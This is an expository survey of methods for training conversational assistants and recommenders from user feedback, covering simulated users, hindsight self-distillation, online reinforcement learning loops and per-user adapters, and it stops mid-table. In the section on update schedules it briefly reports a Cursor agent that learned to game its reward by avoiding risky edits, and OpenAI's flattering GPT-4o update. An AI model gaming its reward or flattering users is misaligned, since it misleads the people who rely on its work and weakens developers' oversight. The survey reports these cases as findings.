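In *Expectation Confirmation Preference Optimization for Multi-Turn Conversational Recommendation Agent*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a second language model to write the better response. Their method, ECPO, is named after a theory in consumer research that people's satisfaction comes from comparing what they expected with what they got.

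They began with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it to imitate successful dialogues between a GPT-4o mini recommender and a simulated user. ECPO then improved this supervised version in four steps:

1. **Score each turn.** The simulated user, which knows the target item, compares the recommender's response with what it expected. It gives up to 2 points for flexibility, 2 for coherence and 1 for guiding the user.
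2. **Record the reason.** The simulated user also writes an explanation of why the turn was satisfying or not.
3. **Rewrite the failed turns.** If the score is below a threshold, a rewriting model receives the dialogue up to that point, the response and the explanation. It makes limited changes to that response and leaves the other turns alone.
4. **Train on the pair.** DPO treats the rewritten response as preferred and the original as the worse one.

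In the film example, the explanation might be that the recommender ignored the user's request for something short. The rewriter could then replace "You'll love this epic" with "Would you like something under two hours?" The system would not treat the earlier turns as mistakes.

Using the user's reason to find the bad turn takes far fewer simulated dialogues than trial and error. ECPO needed 500 to build its preference pairs. Methods that tried several replies at each turn and simulated what followed needed 2,500, and they made the recommender worse, probably because the simulated dialogues varied randomly in how they continued.

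Feng and colleagues tested the results on 100 tasks for each of three collections. Success is the share of dialogues in which the recommender found the target item. Win rate is how often its side of the conversation beat that of the GPT-4o mini recommender for flexibility, coherence and guidance. The middle row shows a version whose rewriter followed general human-written instructions instead of a reason for each turn.

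| Training | Books: success | Books: win rate | Games: success | Games: win rate | Yelp: success | Yelp: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Rewrites from general instructions | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| ECPO | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

ECPO made the recommender better at conversation, raising its win rate on all three collections, but barely changed how often it found the right item. On books, the success rate rose from 0.54 to 0.56, which amounts to two more successful dialogues.

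The scoring explains much of this result. It gave all five points for how the recommender conducted the conversation and none for recommending the target. The rewriter also made only small changes, so the pairs mostly taught the model to phrase and time its turns better. Improving the recommendations would require recorded reasons that concern the items themselves, such as a film's length.

The middle row shows how much the individual reasons added. On Yelp, nearly all of the improvement in win rate depended on them. On books and games, general instructions produced most of the improvement but somewhat reduced success.

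Feng and colleagues trained and tested their recommender with the same kind of simulated user, which favours their method. Human annotators also preferred the trained recommender to the GPT-4o mini one, especially for flexibility and guidance, but they were comparing conversations rather than looking for a book themselves.

### Rewarding the right item

*User Simulator-Guided Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Reasoning LLM-based Conversational Recommendation* (Xiang, Pan and Wei, 2026) describes SMTPO, which includes the target item in the reward. The recommender earns a point if the target appears in its list of ten, and up to another point for ranking it near the top. It also earns a reward for describing the user's tastes accurately, and smaller checks enforce the format of its answer.

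SMTPO is unusual in using its simulated user during recommendation as well as training. The simulated user reads the conversation and the latest list, then writes the feedback it predicts the user would give. It isn't given the target at this stage. A retrieval program uses the feedback to find 20 candidates, and the recommender picks and ranks ten of them. The loop can run for five rounds without further input from the real user.

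On INSPIRED, a collection of about 1,000 film dialogues, the share of cases with the target in the top ten rose from 16.1% in the first round to 27.3% in the fifth, compared with 25.7% for the best earlier system. On the larger ReDial collection, the margin was smaller (27.0% to 26.4%).

Xiang and colleagues also tested whether the feedback itself caused the improvement over five rounds. The final figure was only 16.7% when the simulated user couldn't see the recommendations and 18.1% when irrelevant chat replaced the feedback, so the recommender benefited from feedback on its actual list.

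One of their examples makes it less clear that the recommender was following the reasons in that feedback. The user had asked for superhero films, and the target was *Joker*. The simulated user kept asking for superhero team-ups with epic battles. Little in this feedback pointed to *Joker*, but the recommender inferred a taste for dark, character-driven crime films and moved *Joker* to third place and then first.

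*SimRec* (2026) takes a related approach, in which a simulated user describes how a recommendation fails to match the current request. It keeps the user's long-term tastes separate and lets the recommender look them up with a tool. For the film user, this separation would help keep the recommender from treating "too long for tonight" as a permanent dislike of long films.

### Learning from the next message

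Language models can often correct a mistake once a user has pointed it out. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use this ability to train a model on complaints without writing better responses. Their method, a form of self-distillation, trains the model to respond from the start as it would have if it had already seen the user's next message.

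The program first takes a conversation $x$, the model's answer $y$ and the user's next message $o$. It then adds $o$ to the original request, labelled as a future message, and has the same model recalculate the probability of every token in the answer it already gave. For token $y_i$, the training signal is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. A negative value means that the token looks worse in hindsight, so training makes it less likely. A positive value makes it more likely.

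Suppose the film answer described the epic as "three-hour", and the model originally gave that word a probability of 20%. If the probability falls to 5% after the model sees "too long", the signal is log(0.05/0.20), or about −1.4. A neutral word that goes from 30% to 33% gets about +0.1. The complaint therefore mainly affects the part of the answer that caused it, whereas a single reward of −1 would lower the probability of every word.

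The full objective compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just those in the answer:

$$L = \sum_i \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, \bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. The bar on the second $\pi$ means the hindsight probabilities stay fixed during each update, so the ordinary model moves towards them. After training, the model answers from $x$ alone.

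Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that a filter had selected for signs of feedback, such as corrections and requests for revision. They repeated the test on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations. These are the scores of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Test | Before training | Filtered conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
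| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains from filtered conversations were small but appeared on every test. Random conversations brought smaller gains on three tests and slight losses on the other two. A model half the size improved much more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on maths and coding. When the researchers instead trained this smaller model to imitate the answers in the logs, its AlpacaEval score dropped to 18.9. Those answers came from the older models GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and users had complained about many of the answers. The rise to 46.1 must therefore have come from the users' messages.

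The personalisation tests used simulated users and gave much larger effects. In the first, a simulated user wanted summaries to be concise, casual and suitable for beginners. The smaller model beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and in over 95% after 200. Training it this way worked at least as well as putting a full description of the user's preferences in the prompt. When the user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted.

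Another test introduced three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each, and the model kept the earlier ones as it learned the later ones. In both experiments, the language model that simulated the user also judged the results. The simulated users also had clear preferences and reacted consistently, which makes learning much easier than it would be with people.

### What the next message can teach

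Many follow-up messages aren't feedback. In one of Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, a user asks for an email and then asks what 27 × 4 is. The hindsight probabilities barely change, so the model learns almost nothing from the second message, as it should. Sometimes, though, a change of subject produces a weakly positive signal. A user who gives up on finding a film and asks about the weather could then be counted as slightly satisfied, which would be a false accept.

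When part of a user's complaint is "I have seen it", the model would give that film a lower probability after reading the complaint. A weight update based on this would also lower the film's probability for users who haven't seen it. Self-distillation therefore suits this part of the complaint only if the user has a personal copy of the model, and even then a list of watched films would be simpler.

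The form of the feedback also matters. Kara and Ersoy found that a reference solution lowered the probability of correct steps as well as wrong ones, because it worded the correct steps differently. A critique that repeated the correct steps word for word and changed only the wrong one concentrated the signal on the mistake. ECPO's instruction to make limited changes to a failed turn may help for a similar reason.

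Agents that use software tools often get feedback even less informative than a short complaint. In an example from *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), an agent makes up a customer's details, looks them up and gets only "user not found". The proposed method condenses later events into a short note for each turn, so that the correction applies to the turn where the agent invented the details. Across three sets of tasks, it matched or beat training on a single reward while using an eighth as many practice runs. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) reports only modest gains from hindsight alone and proposes that the agent also learn to predict the feedback.

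### Adding the user's history

RLHI, the method in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, combines a complaint with a summary of what the same user wanted in earlier conversations. Unlike self-distillation, RLHI has the model write a new answer, revising the unsatisfactory one in light of the user's next message. DPO then trains the model on the pair of answers, with the summary in the prompt. If the film user had often asked for short answers, the revised recommendation would also be brief.

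Chat logs contain plenty of feedback to learn from. A language model classified 26.5% of user messages in WildChat as renewed attempts that included feedback, and 1.25% as praise. After the fifth turn, such attempts made up 83% of messages.

To test RLHI on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 model compare Llama's answers with ChatGPT's original ones from the user's point of view. Without further training, Llama won 32.5% of comparisons. Training on rewrites produced without the complaint or the first answer raised this to 46.3%, and training on rewrites that used the complaint raised it to 52.0%, so the complaints contributed about 6 of the 20 points gained. Summarising the user's history when answering, as well as in training, raised the figure to 54.9%. Ten people each judged 50 turns and preferred the trained model to the original model 72.6% of the time.

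RLHI filtered out low-quality examples, including rewrites that a reward model scored below the original answer. Without these filters, the gain shrank from about 23 points to 2.5. Training the model to imitate only the preferred answers also worked less well than training it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Both findings may help explain why Liu and colleagues had mixed results when they trained models to imitate answers written using real complaints.

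RLHI can also learn from requests that drew no complaint. It samples 64 answers, scores them with a reward model that takes the user's history into account, and pairs the best with the worst. This version scored 61.0% on a measure of how well answers suited the individual, compared with 52.7% when the reward model did not use the history.

These experiments all used a fixed dataset. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, the researchers kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones written by Llama. Some complaints therefore became feedback on answers the user had never seen. Kleine Buening and colleagues kept the original answers in their WildChat test, but that dataset was also fixed. Users couldn't react to the improved model in either case, so the tests don't show whether repeated rounds of complaints and training would continue to help.

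### Simulated users as training partners

Simulated users can react to a model as it changes, at a scale that would be impractical with people, and a recommender can make thousands of bad suggestions to them without wasting real users' time. They can also give more detailed feedback. ECPO's simulated user scores every turn on three criteria and writes down its reasons, while a real user may type "no" and leave.

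However, simulated users complain differently from real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 language models played customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. About 29% of the people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. When things went badly, people were more likely to make accusations, while the simulated users were more likely to try another approach without complaining.

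The simulated users also tended to give all the necessary details at once, which made the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with the simulated users. After the conversations, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's manner more generously than people did. The people were playing assigned roles, so customers whose flights had really been cancelled might have complained even more.

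The same experiment gives another example of the information a single number can leave out. The benchmark awards 1 if the agent leaves the database in the expected state and 0 if it doesn't. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0 to be successful, and a third of those that scored 1 to be failures or only partial successes.

More capable language models were not reliably more realistic as simulated users, and prompting did not easily fix this. When Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study, some habits improved, but its overall resemblance to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between 24 simulated users and real ones in coding and writing tasks. As a first step towards narrowing the gap, the paper combined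 pairs of simulated users with complementary habits.

For recommenders, the choice of simulated user can change which system looks best. In tests with *UserSimCRS v2* (2025), a toolkit for simulating users, one film recommender ranked last for satisfaction with a rule-based user but first with a language model. It is also hard to measure how realistic rejections are. When Nair and colleagues used a language model to rate this, its ratings had a correlation of 0.48 with people's, but the sample was so small that this could be due to chance.

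Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether these differences matter for training. They trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model prompted to act as a user, and another was the same model after further training on messages people wrote in WildChat. Then 283 people worked on blog posts, stories and personal statements, choosing between two assistants' replies at each turn.

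People chose the assistant trained with the role-playing model over the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance, and the assistant trained with the more realistic user 58.1% of the time. Both trained assistants scored about 89 out of 100 when tested with the role-playing model, but 73 and 83 with the realistic user, so testing only with the role-playing model would have hidden the difference. ECPO's win rates also come from a test that used the same simulated user as training.

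Using a larger language model as the role-player did not significantly improve the assistant unless that model had been trained on people's messages. Giving the role-player a personality, such as impatience, helped somewhat, but less than training it on real messages.

Simulated users can also learn to be difficult. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated user on human conversations, including some in which people had reported the thoughts behind their messages. They then trained it to display 13 realistic behaviours, such as withholding its criteria, changing its demands and refusing to clarify them.

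Phan and colleagues trained agents with a new simulated user that writes a private thought before each message. During training, another model turns the thought and the message into a short coaching note on how the agent's last response could have been better. The agent then learns to favour the parts of its response that look better in light of the note, much as in self-distillation. In tests with nine other simulated users, agents averaged 26.1 points after training with GPT-5.5 as the user, 29.5 after training with the new simulated user, and 31.1 when the coaching notes were added. Phan and colleagues did not test these agents with people, whose private thoughts would not be available for coaching.

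## Updating the model while it serves users

Online updating changes a system while it stays in service, using reactions from real rather than simulated users. The system serves replies, logs what happens next, evaluates the reactions, trains on the results, tests the new weights and replaces the old ones. The loop then repeats with users' reactions to the updated model.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source version of this loop built for OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on the user's computer and can read files and use other programs. Most of the method would also work in a dialogue about films, although OpenClaw is not a recommender.

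### Serving, judging and training at once

Wang and colleagues divide the work among four components. A server runs the current model and answers requests. The environment, which for a personal assistant is the user's device, returns whatever happens next. A judge scores each reply based on the reaction to it, and a trainer computes new weights. These run independently, so the server can answer one user while the judge processes another's reaction and the trainer prepares an update. Nobody has to wait for training to finish, but the system needs a lot of hardware. Only two of the eight graphics processors in the experiments were used to answer users.

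The trainer sends new weights to the server at set points, so users always get a consistent model. Some training systems are less strict, such as PipelineRL, which SemiAnalysis says can swap the weights while the model is still generating a response. This reduces waiting time, but one version of the model may start a response and another finish it.

The judge can't assess a reply until the user has reacted to it. Each new request to the server includes the user's latest message, which is the reaction to the previous reply. A session identifier lets the server match it to the right conversation. When the agent has used a tool, the tool's output serves as the reaction, so a passed test counts in the agent's favour and an error message counts against it. The trainer ignores requests in which the agent is only doing housekeeping, such as organising its memory.

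This design can't learn from the last reply in a session, because no user message follows it. The model therefore learns mostly from users who are patient enough to write a complaint such as "too long", since a user who closes the film app in disgust supplies no training data.

The judge is a language model that reads the reply and the user's reaction, then votes +1 for good, −1 for bad or 0 for unclear. It votes several times, and the majority vote becomes the reward. If the votes on the three-hour epic are −1, −1 and 0, the reward is −1. If three votes were independent and each was right 80% of the time, at least two would be right about 90% of the time. But these votes come from the same model with the same instructions, so a message that misleads it once will probably mislead it again.

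Wang and colleagues instruct the judge to count thanks or moving on as success, and any request for a change as failure. That rule is reasonable for correcting homework, but a film recommender would need a different one because people steer it by asking for changes. A user who says "Good, but something more recent?" may be getting closer to a film they like, but this judge would score the turn −1.

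### Two signals from one message

A vote shows whether a reply was good or bad, but not how to improve it. The judge therefore also decides whether the user's reaction contains a useful correction, and if so writes a hint of one to three sentences. For "Too long, and I have seen it", the hint might be "Suggest a film under two hours." The model that wrote the reply then recalculates the reply's probabilities with the hint added to the conversation. This is close to Kleine Buening and colleagues' self-distillation, except that the model gets a hint instead of the user's whole message.

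The loss, the quantity that training makes small, combines both signals. For the token at position $i$ of the reply, it is

$$L_i = w_{\text{vote}} L_i^{\text{vote}} + w_{\text{hint}} L_i^{\text{hint}}$$

Wang and colleagues set both weights, $w_{\text{vote}}$ and $w_{\text{hint}}$, to 1. The first term uses the majority vote $r$:

$$L_i^{\text{vote}} = -\min\big(\rho_i r,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{lo}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{hi}})\, r\big)$$

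Here $\rho_i$ is the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clip works as in PPO, with $\varepsilon_{\text{lo}}$ at 0.2 and $\varepsilon_{\text{hi}}$ at 0.28. A vote of −1 makes every token in the reply less likely. In ordinary training, $r$ would be compared with the average reward of several replies to the same message, but a live user sees only one reply, so there is no average to compare it with.

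The second term is more selective:

$$L_i^{\text{hint}} = -\sum_{v \in S_i} \min\big(\rho_v A_v,\ \text{clip}(\rho_v,\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{lo}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{hi}})\, A_v\big)$$

$$A_v = q_v \cdot \text{clip}\left(\log \frac{\pi(v \mid s, h)}{\pi(v \mid s)},\ -C,\ C\right)$$

- $S_i$ is the set of four tokens that the model considered most likely at position $i$, and $v$ is one of them.
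- $\rho_v$ is the new probability of $v$ divided by the old one.
- $s$ is the conversation plus the reply up to that position, and $h$ is the hint.
- $\pi(v \mid s)$ and $\pi(v \mid s, h)$ are the model's probabilities for $v$ without and with the hint, before the update.
- $q_v$ is the share of $v$ in the total probability of the four tokens.
- $C$ limits how far the hint can move a token, and was 1 in the assistant experiments.

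Suppose the hint lowers the probability of "three-hour" from 20% to 5%, as the full complaint did in the self-distillation example. The clip limits the resulting signal of −1.4 to −1. If the four most likely tokens had a total probability of 80%, the word's original 20% is a quarter of that, so $A_v$ is −0.25. A word such as "short" would get a positive value at the same position even though the model hadn't used it, whereas the vote applies only to the words in the reply.

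Every clear reaction yields a vote, but only some also yield a hint. "Thanks, looks good," for example, contains no hint to extract. The trainer discards a turn if the vote is 0 and there is no hint.

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses verbal feedback instead of votes. It first trains a model on logged responses, each labelled with the feedback it received, such as "too long" for a bad one. The model is then prompted with the label for an ideal reaction, generates new responses, and trains again on those responses and the fresh feedback they receive. In pilot experiments, this matched or beat training on scores.

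### Keeping the hints from doing harm

A bad hint can make training unstable. If a hint lowered the probability of "three-hour" from 20% to 0.001%, the logarithm of the ratio would be about −9.9, and that one word could dominate the update. Clipping the logarithm to −1 prevents this. Wang and colleagues tested the clip on a model that solves maths problems with tools. Without the clip, responses kept getting longer until about half hit the length limit, compared with about a fifth when the clip was used.

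Choosing among hints is the other safeguard. The judge writes three, and the trainer picks the one with the largest overlap

$$O(h) = \sum_i \left| S_i \cap S_i^{h} \right|$$

where $S_i^h$ is the set of the four likeliest tokens once the model has seen hint $h$. The trainer counts how many of the original four remain in that set at each position and adds up the counts. High overlap means that the hint mostly reorders words the model was already considering, and such updates are steadier than ones that push it towards words it would almost never use.

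In a test with a 32-billion-parameter assistant, the combined method took 12.5 sessions to learn users' preferences when it chose hints by overlap and 16.1 when it chose them at random. Votes alone took 15.8, so randomly chosen hints gave no benefit. But the overlap rule also gives a nearly perfect score to a hint that contains no real correction, because such a hint barely changes the probabilities. The method therefore depends on the judge to reject empty hints before the trainer compares them.

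### Ten sessions with simulated users

Wang and colleagues tested the loop with three users simulated by a language model. A student wanted homework help without bold text, numbered lists or other signs of AI writing. A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted warm comments. The opening message of each session didn't mention these preferences. They counted a preference as learned once the assistant's first reply satisfied it in three sessions in a row.

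The table gives the number of sessions this took, averaged over five runs. Mem0 and Cognee are memory and skill-evolution methods, which store what they learn outside the model.

| Method | Three users sharing a model | Each user separately |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

With a shared model, weight updates were clearly faster than memory. With one user at a time, the two were equally fast on average, though for the student, Mem0 needed 13.4 sessions and the combined method needed 19.2.

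Wang and colleagues suggest that sharing a model helps because the three users' preferences are related, so learning one helps with the others. Three users also produce training data faster than one. But their wishes never conflicted, because each user brought a different kind of task and the model could tell from the request which style to use. The advantage may not extend to users whose wishes do conflict. If two users make the same request for a film, but one wants an epic and the other something short, their reactions would pull the shared weights in opposite directions.

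The preferences were also easy to check. Grading comments counted as too brief if they were under 100 tokens, and as warm if they used phrases such as "well done!" The simulated users asked for revisions until they were satisfied, which real users often don't do. The result of 10.3 sessions therefore shows that the loop works when feedback is consistent and plentiful, but it is a poor estimate of how long the loop would take with a real person.

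### How often to replace the model

Wang and colleagues start a training step after every 16 samples. Other systems update every few hours, overnight or with each named release.

| Schedule | Example | Soonest a complaint can take effect | Age of the data | Chance to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small batches | OpenClaw-RL, 16 samples | Within a few sessions | Very recent | Very little |
| Every few hours | Cursor's coding agent, about 5 hours | The same day | Mostly from the current version | Automatic test suites |
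| Nightly | Training while the user sleeps | The next day | Up to a day | A few hours |
| Per release | Named models, every few months | Months later | Often from older versions | Long trials and human review |

Training on stale data can make a model overcorrect. Suppose last week's film model suggested too many long films and drew 500 complaints, and an update has since fixed this. If the trainer uses the same complaints again, the model may stop suggesting long films even to people who want them. Jackson and colleagues give this risk as one reason for Cursor's five-hour cycle, which ensures that nearly all the training data come from the version currently in use. They also say that the signal is noisy and that progress needs large batches. Few services could collect a large batch in five hours, but Cursor has heavy traffic. Even its smaller model for code suggestions handles over 400 million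 requests a day.

Cursor deploys a new version of its agent only if it passes regression tests, and the company has also compared versions on live users. With the improved model, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The tests don't catch every problem. Jackson and colleagues noticed only by monitoring live use that one version had learned to game its reward by avoiding risky edits. ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* reports that after training on accepted and rejected suggestions, Cursor's code-suggestion model made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted a larger share of them.

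In OpenClaw-RL's published algorithm, the trainer sends each finished update to the server without testing it. This may be tolerable with a single user and a small learning rate, because the user will soon object to a bad update, but a service with thousands of users would expose them all to each untested update.

A slower schedule makes testing possible but doesn't guarantee that the tests measure the right thing. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o, for example, was a normal release. Participants at the 2026 AI Engineer World's Fair, a conference, discussed the point that developers need more than a production log and a critique to establish whether training has helped. They also need tasks they can replay and a way to score them. Replayable tasks are hard to create for a film recommender, since nobody can replay a user's evening with a different suggestion.

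Some companies combine user feedback with human review. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2026) describes an enterprise agent whose developers did this and released changes in stages, which limits how many people a bad update can reach before someone notices. They replaced the 70-billion-parameter model that routed requests with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, which was 96% accurate and responded much faster.

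*Position* (2026) argues that a deployed agent that receives a reward but learns only when an engineer intervenes will "leave performance on the table indefinitely". The argument is strongest where the reward is reliable. In a conversation, the judge has to infer the reward, so updating faster also means acting on the judge's mistakes sooner.

### Training overnight

A personal assistant can be trained while its user sleeps. *Sleep-Time Training* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages. In the first, a stronger model rewrites the day's flawed attempts, the system replays each corrected version to check that it works, and the assistant learns to imitate those that pass. In the second, the stronger model finds the earliest faulty step in a new attempt and replaces only that step. The assistant then finishes the task itself and is trained on the comparison between the original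 attempt and the repaired one.

The test covered four days for one synthetic user, with three nights of training. Scores out of 100 combined task completion, efficiency and respect for the user's preferences. After the third night, the trained assistant, which has 4 billion parameters, scored 40.8. Two memory methods scored 20.9 and 20.6, and a version of OpenClaw-RL scored 21.8. When the prompts no longer mentioned any preference, the trained assistant still scored 39.3.

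OpenClaw-RL was at a disadvantage because this version used votes without hints. The nightly method also trained on demonstrations written by a far stronger model, GPT-5.6-Luna, which the other methods used only to manage memories or to judge. Some of the gap may therefore come from copying the stronger model. Liu, He and colleagues could also reset their simulated services and try a task again, which a deployed assistant can't do once it has sent an email.

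Each night's training took 1.5 to 2.6 hours on eight high-end processors, depending on the model. That is short enough to finish overnight, but a lot of computing for one person's assistant.

### Forgetting and per-user adapters

Weight updates can erase abilities the model already had. The model uses the same weights for many tasks, and each update improves performance on the current batch without preserving performance on tasks outside it. A month of complaints about long films could make a recommender worse at suggesting epics, or at something unrelated, such as following a request for a French film. The drop in maths and coding that Kleine Buening and colleagues saw in their smaller model may be an example.

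The nightly training gave more encouraging results. After three nights, the assistant scored 45.4 on the first day's tasks, 48.4 on the second day's and 50.6 on the third day's. But the same 20 kinds of task came back every day, so each night's training also gave it practice on the earlier ones. The test didn't include skills the assistant had stopped using, which are most at risk of being forgotten.

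A common way to limit the damage is to leave the main weights alone and train a small addition to them, called an adapter. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

in place of a weight matrix $W$. $W$ stays fixed, and training changes only $B$ and $A$, two narrow matrices whose product has the same shape as $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 32, meaning that $B$ has 32 columns and $A$ has 32 rows, holds about 262,000, or 1.6% as many.

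If each user has a separate adapter, a misread complaint can spoil only that user's suggestions, and the operator can undo the harm by deleting the adapter. Separate adapters also keep one person's habits out of the model that others use. An adapter may still encode private information, and Wang and colleagues warn that this could make a personal model a target for attack.

An adapter limits the effects of a bad update but doesn't prevent it. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) trained a separate adapter for each of four environments. In one, where the agent managed files through a set of apps, a form of self-distillation lowered the success rate from 57.7% to 44.8%, even though the agent was learning from its own attempts at similar tasks.

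Adapters for individual users also have little data to learn from, and a service with a million users would have to test a million models. In *Continual learning for AI agents*, Chase (2026) notes that developers could train one adapter per user but mostly update the model for the whole agent. Cursor is exploring a middle course, which is to train one adapter for each organisation or type of work.

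### When a note is enough

Mirtaheri and colleagues ran the most direct comparison between updating weights and keeping written records. Their agent, a model with 9 billion parameters, worked through 109 tasks, including repairing code and correcting database queries. The written records were earlier attempts and their results, added to the text the model reads. The weight updates used reinforcement learning on 16 attempts at a time. Each task counted towards the score before the agent had learned from it.

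| Average success rate | Fixed weights | Updated weights |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 28.8% | 37.0% |
| Best memory | 49.4% | 51.6% |

Memory alone improved results more than twice as much as weight updates alone, and adding weight updates to memory gained only about two more points. The comparison favored weight updates in one respect, because a live user wouldn't supply 16 scored attempts at the same request. The scores also came from automatic graders, which are more reliable than users' reactions.

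Updating the weights did correct one bad habit. The agent's memory of earlier database tasks had increasingly led it to submit answers without first running a query to check them. When the researchers added reinforcement learning, it resumed checking, and its success rate on those tasks rose from 32.7% to 36.3%.

These results fit with the tie between memory and weight updates for single users of OpenClaw. There, the model could already write plainly or warmly and only needed to be told which style the user wanted. In the overnight experiment, a small model often failed at the tasks themselves, and notes helped much less. A note works when the model can already do what the note asks. If the film recommender suggests short films when prompted to, the note "prefers films under two hours" is enough. If it still suggests longer films despite the note, it needs training or a filter on running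 time.

Facts that change should also be kept in notes outside the model's weights. In Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, a speaker from the company Trajectory says an agent should probably not learn through training that a firm has left the stock exchange. A user's "I have seen it" is the same kind of fact. Notes also remain usable when a new model replaces the old one, whereas an adapter works only with the model it was trained on. However, the model has to read its notes every time, which uses context space and computing power.

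Even a fault that affects everyone may not require a weight update. Chase distinguishes the model from its harness, which is the code and standing instructions that every copy of an agent shares. If many users complain that the recommender ignores running times, a developer can add one instruction to the harness, test it and remove it if it causes trouble.

*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a method between storing notes and updating the model's weights. The system stores preferences as written notes and uses a short list of numbers for each user to choose which notes to give the model. It adjusts only those numbers, based on the user's next message. Words such as "redo" count against the notes it just used, and words such as "thanks" count in their favour. The adjustment is smaller if the message has little to do with the previous exchange. Polite thanks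 can still reinforce the wrong note, but the mistake affects only which notes the model receives for that user.

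## What live recommenders have achieved

Several large services have used their own customers to test systems that learn from complaints. In the recommender tests, complaints fell by at most about 3%, a much smaller improvement than those reported with simulated users. An earlier test on Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, produced a larger effect, but only on the requests that the system changed.

### From a tap to a changed feed

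Shape Your Feed, the Meta system that Xu and colleagues describe, accepts typed comments, speech and taps. It can also show buttons beside a post with feedback options that a language model has written for that post. Someone who dislikes a clip could object to its subject or its style instead of choosing from a fixed list.

Suppose the film user taps "Fewer romantic comedies" on a clip. The complaint goes into the user's written profile, where repeated complaints strengthen an entry. The smaller language model that checks posts against this profile scores a whole list of them in one pass, giving positive scores for matches with likes and negative scores for matches with dislikes. After removing the posts below the threshold, the system ranks the rest by

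$$s_{\text{final}} = \alpha\,\hat{y}_{v \mid S} + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{y}_{u,v}$$

Here $\hat{y}_{v \mid S}$ is the score of post $v$ against the profile $S$, and $\hat{y}_{u,v}$ is the ordinary ranking system's estimate of how likely user $u$ is to engage with the post. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the profile counts.

The following invented example sets $\alpha$ to 0.3 and the threshold to −0.5:

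| Post | Match with profile | Predicted engagement | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic comedy clip | −0.8 | 0.9 | Removed (would be 0.39) |
| Animated film trailer | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Cookery video | 0 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

The user has watched many romantic comedies, so the ordinary ranking system predicts they will watch this one. Without the threshold, the clip would rank above the cookery video despite the complaint.

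Meta's ordinary ranking system already predicted how likely users were to click "Show less", but those predictions hardly reflected users' stated preferences. Xu and colleagues found that the 90th percentile of the predicted probability was 0.208 for posts that matched those preferences and 0.199 for posts that didn't.

A dislike updates the user's profile and can change their feed immediately. The scoring model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, is trained separately and offline. Because few users give explicit feedback, Xu and colleagues first trained it on labels from a panel of larger language models. They then ran repeated rounds of DPO on pairs of posts based on real dismissals and "Show less" clicks, using the panel where user feedback was missing. A single dismissal can later become a small part of the training data for everyone's scoring model.

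Meta's scoring model was 95.8% accurate on 1,029 examples labelled by people. The published results imply that only about 9% of the posts matched the user's profile, so a model that never found a match would still have been about 91% accurate. Meta's model found 75% of the matching posts, and 76% of the posts it selected were matches.

### What changed for Meta's users

Xu and colleagues ran an A/B test for several months, randomly assigning adults in the United States and Canada to different versions of the service. One group had the full system. Another had the new buttons, but tapping them did not change the feed. The table compares both versions with Meta's existing service.

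| Measure | New buttons only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
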